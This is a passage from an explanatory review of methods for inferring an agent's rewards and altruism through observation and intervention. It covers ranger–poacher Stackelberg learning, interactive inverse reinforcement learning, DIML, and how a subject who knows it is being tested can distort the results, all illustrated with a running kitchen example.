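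The required warm-up can be very long because its length includes the factor exp(2βS), where S is a limit on the overall size of the weights. This factor is about 7 when βS = 1 and about 22,000 when βS = 5. A follower with strong preferences who chooses precisely may give the same response almost every time, so the leader has to wait a long time for exceptions. In practice, the algorithm can run with a short warm-up or none.

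Bergerault and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulation of Cameroon's Lobéké National Park that uses records of elephant movements. Rangers choose among 23 patrol schedules, and a poacher sees how often the rangers use each schedule and picks one of 23 places. The poacher likes places with many animals and dislikes patrols, and full patrol cover reduces a place's value by two thirds. The algorithm had to learn three weights from up to 1,600 poacher actions.

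The active algorithm roughly matched or beat every alternative, including choosing patrols at random and watching an equilibrium that others had already computed. The best equilibrium-watching method did nearly as well on the original objective, but the active algorithm clearly beat those methods when the rangers reused the inferred rewards for ten other objectives, such as protecting particular parts of the park.

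This test shows the value of active choice more than the failure of a fixed policy. With 23 possible responses, each patrol policy gives 22 equations for only three weights, so one fixed policy would usually be enough with unlimited data. A second simulation made information scarcer by letting only one of the leader's actions affect the follower's reward. The algorithm quickly found that action, while random choice mostly tried actions that had no effect, and the algorithm's advantage grew with the number of such actions.

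The results cover single-step, two-player games in which the leader knows the follower's precision, and they concern the follower's total reward. To measure altruism this way, Ben would have to include his own benefit as one of the features and vary it separately from everything Ada gains for herself.

### Changing one's own behaviour over many steps

*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021) uses a similar approach with a partner who acts over many steps. Two agents share a reward function that only one of them knows. In each episode, the other agent, the learner, commits to a policy, and the informed partner sees it and responds, so the learner is effectively designing an environment for its partner. In one test, the agents move a cart through a maze. At every step, the learner unlocks two of the four doors around the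 cart, and the partner, who knows where three rewards are, chooses which way to go.

A learner can change the environment to measure how strongly its partner wants something, even if the partner never makes a mistake. Suppose Ada likes a spotless kitchen best, a clear counter second and a mess least. Ben offers her a choice between a clear counter and a gamble that ends in either a spotless kitchen or a mess. If she turns down the gamble when the chance of a spotless kitchen is 50% but takes it at 70%, then she values a clear counter at between 50 and 70 on a scale where a mess is 0 and a spotless kitchen is 100.

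Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that if the learner could create any transition probabilities, then for every reward function there would be a single learner policy that reveals it. The partner's best response to that policy would determine the rewards up to their scale and an added constant. One fixed policy can still fail, because the revealing policy depends on the rewards, which the learner doesn't know yet. But the learner can use the result to check a guess about the rewards in one episode.

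Few learners have that much power over their surroundings, so Kleine Büning and colleagues also give a more practical algorithm. The learner picks a reward function at random from those that fit all the responses so far, plays the best policy for it, and uses the response to rule out more candidates. The learner's average loss shrinks to zero as long as any wrong guess that leads to a bad joint plan can also produce a response that rules out that guess.

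In the maze, the learner did much better after a few episodes than a method that had seen only the response to its first policy. The researchers then paired the learner with a partner who made mistakes, without giving it the partner's precision. More records from the same maze layout improved the inferred rewards, but records from new layouts improved them much more. These results are averages over only five or ten runs, though the same pattern appeared in randomly generated environments.

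Because the partner and the learner share a reward function, the partner gains nothing that the learner doesn't gain too, so the question of motive doesn't arise. A maze could measure Ada's concern for Ben only if some of the rewards went to him alone and she had to give up some of her own to steer him towards them.

### What a learner's mistakes add

People who are new to a kitchen try things out, so an observer sees some variety without intervening. Abdel Sadek and colleagues calculate how much an observer can recover by watching one agent learn. An observer who assumes only that the agent has no regret in the long run can find its best action by guessing that it is whatever the agent did last. If the agent faces the same choice repeatedly and rewards are between 0 and 1, these guesses lose at most 1 more in total reward than the agent's own mistakes do.

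The same assumption doesn't let us reliably infer how strong a preference is. Suppose Ada helps on her first evening and every evening after that. She may strongly prefer helping, or she may be indifferent and have settled into a habit. She has no regret in either case, so no method can guarantee a good estimate of how much she values helping.

An observer can recover more from an agent whose choices gradually approach the noisy choice rule. The observer counts how often the agent takes each action and converts the frequencies into differences in reward. Suppose Ada helps on half of her first 20 evenings and 73% of the later ones. Over 200 evenings, she would help about 71% of the time. With F, R and M all 0, the observer would infer a λ of 0.63, close to the true 0.67. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the agent learns fast enough, the average error falls at roughly the rate T^(−1/2)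 over T choices. The guarantee is weaker if the agent rarely takes some of its actions, and they only conjecture similar guarantees for predicting its policy.

These results describe one agent learning alone. With a partner, the events that change Ada's behaviour may be better evidence of her motive than the behaviour she ends up with. If she starts helping more after evenings when Ben returned a favour, she is probably a reciprocator. If she does so after seeing how much her help did for him, she is more likely to be acting out of concern. This difference would no longer be visible once she had settled at 73%.

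*DIML* (An and Du, 2026) uses reactions of this kind to infer the payoff rule that a group of agents is learning from. Its examples include road tolls and the bonuses that online platforms pay, where outsiders can often see what people do but not how the rule works. The method starts with a candidate rule and calculates what each agent would have earned from every available action, given what the others did. It then uses a learning model to predict the agents' next actions from these payoffs, and adjusts the rule to make the recorded actions more likely.

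Suppose Ada has no initial preference and gives equal weight to her old view and the latest evening's payoffs. Tonight Ben washes her pans. One proposed rule pays her 2 more for helping on an evening when he does this. Under that rule, her estimate of the advantage of helping rises to 1, and she should help tomorrow with a probability of 73%. Under another rule, which pays nothing extra, the probability stays at 50%. If she helps tomorrow, that slightly favours the first rule, even though the observer never saw her payoffs.

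An and Du prove that noisy choices reveal the differences between the payoffs of an agent's actions, for each combination of actions by the others. The choices don't reveal a payment that Ada receives whatever she does, and if the observer doesn't know β, they don't reveal the scale of the differences. DIML recovered these differences well in simulated games with three to 300 agents. It did much worse when An and Du gave it the wrong learning settings, such as the wrong precision, especially at predicting what agents would do after their way of learning changed.

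An and Du criticise methods that infer each agent's rewards separately for confusing preferences with external incentives. DIML can make the opposite mistake, because it assumes that agents are selfish. If helping lowers Ada's reward by 1 but she acts as though it raises it by 1, DIML will infer a rule that gives her 1 for helping. An auditor who knew the true rule could subtract it and find an unexplained 2. That might reflect concern for Ben, enjoyment of helping, or an expected return favour, which the model can't account for because its agents don't plan ahead.

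### When the agent knows about the test

The intervention methods assume that Ada responds only to the policy or situation she currently faces. If she knows that Ben is testing her, she can also consider how her response will affect what he does next. Suppose he stops washing her pans for one evening to see whether she helps anyway, and she expects him to stop for good if she does. If clean pans are worth 2 to her, the altruist's log-odds of helping fall from 1 to −1. She helps 27% of the time, and Ben infers that λ = 0. A selfish cook who expects a reward worth 2 for passing the test would help 73% of the time and look like the altruist. A poacher who realised that the rangers were learning from him could avoid his favourite place for a while to draw the patrols elsewhere.

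Ben could reduce this problem by not announcing his tests. If Ada thinks any given evening has a 5% chance of being a test, the incentive to influence the result shrinks from 2 to 0.1, and the error in λ falls from 0.67 to 0.03.

But some changes work only if Ada knows about them. A last round removes F only if she knows it is the last; otherwise she would go on helping in the hope of a favour. A machine removes her concern only if she knows it is a machine. An experimenter can instead hide a future round, as Johnsen and Kvaløy did with their surprise second meeting. Ben's benefit is easier to vary without arousing suspicion, because how much he needs an onion changes from evening to evening.

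Repeating the test with different benefits to Ben can also help. Let C be the amount that wanting to look kind adds to Ada's log-odds. In an anonymous last round with no confusion, her log-odds are 3λ − 1 + C when Ben gains 3 and 6λ − 1 + C when he gains 6. Subtracting the first from the second removes C and leaves 3λ. This method fails if she thinks that larger kindnesses make a better impression. If C rises from 1 to 2 when the benefit doubles, a selfish cook (λ = 0) will appear to have λ = 1/3. Repetition also gives her more chances to work out what Ben is measuring.

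Ben could promise not to act on what he learns, but Ada would have to believe him. The rangers can't make that promise, because they are testing the poacher to plan their patrols. They would need a model of a poacher who plans across the whole series of tests. Bergerault and colleagues leave learning in games with several steps as an open problem.

An observer who can't remove the incentive to look kind may still be able to limit its effect by raising the cost of helping. Suppose that helping costs Ada 5 and gives Ben 10, and that she still helps 73% of the time in an anonymous last round. If she isn't confused, 10λ − 5 + C = 1, where λ is the weight she gives to Ben's payoff and C is what she gains by looking kind. If C were 0, λ would be 0.6. If C were at most 2, λ would be at least 0.4. But if C could be as high as 6, she might not care about Ben at all.
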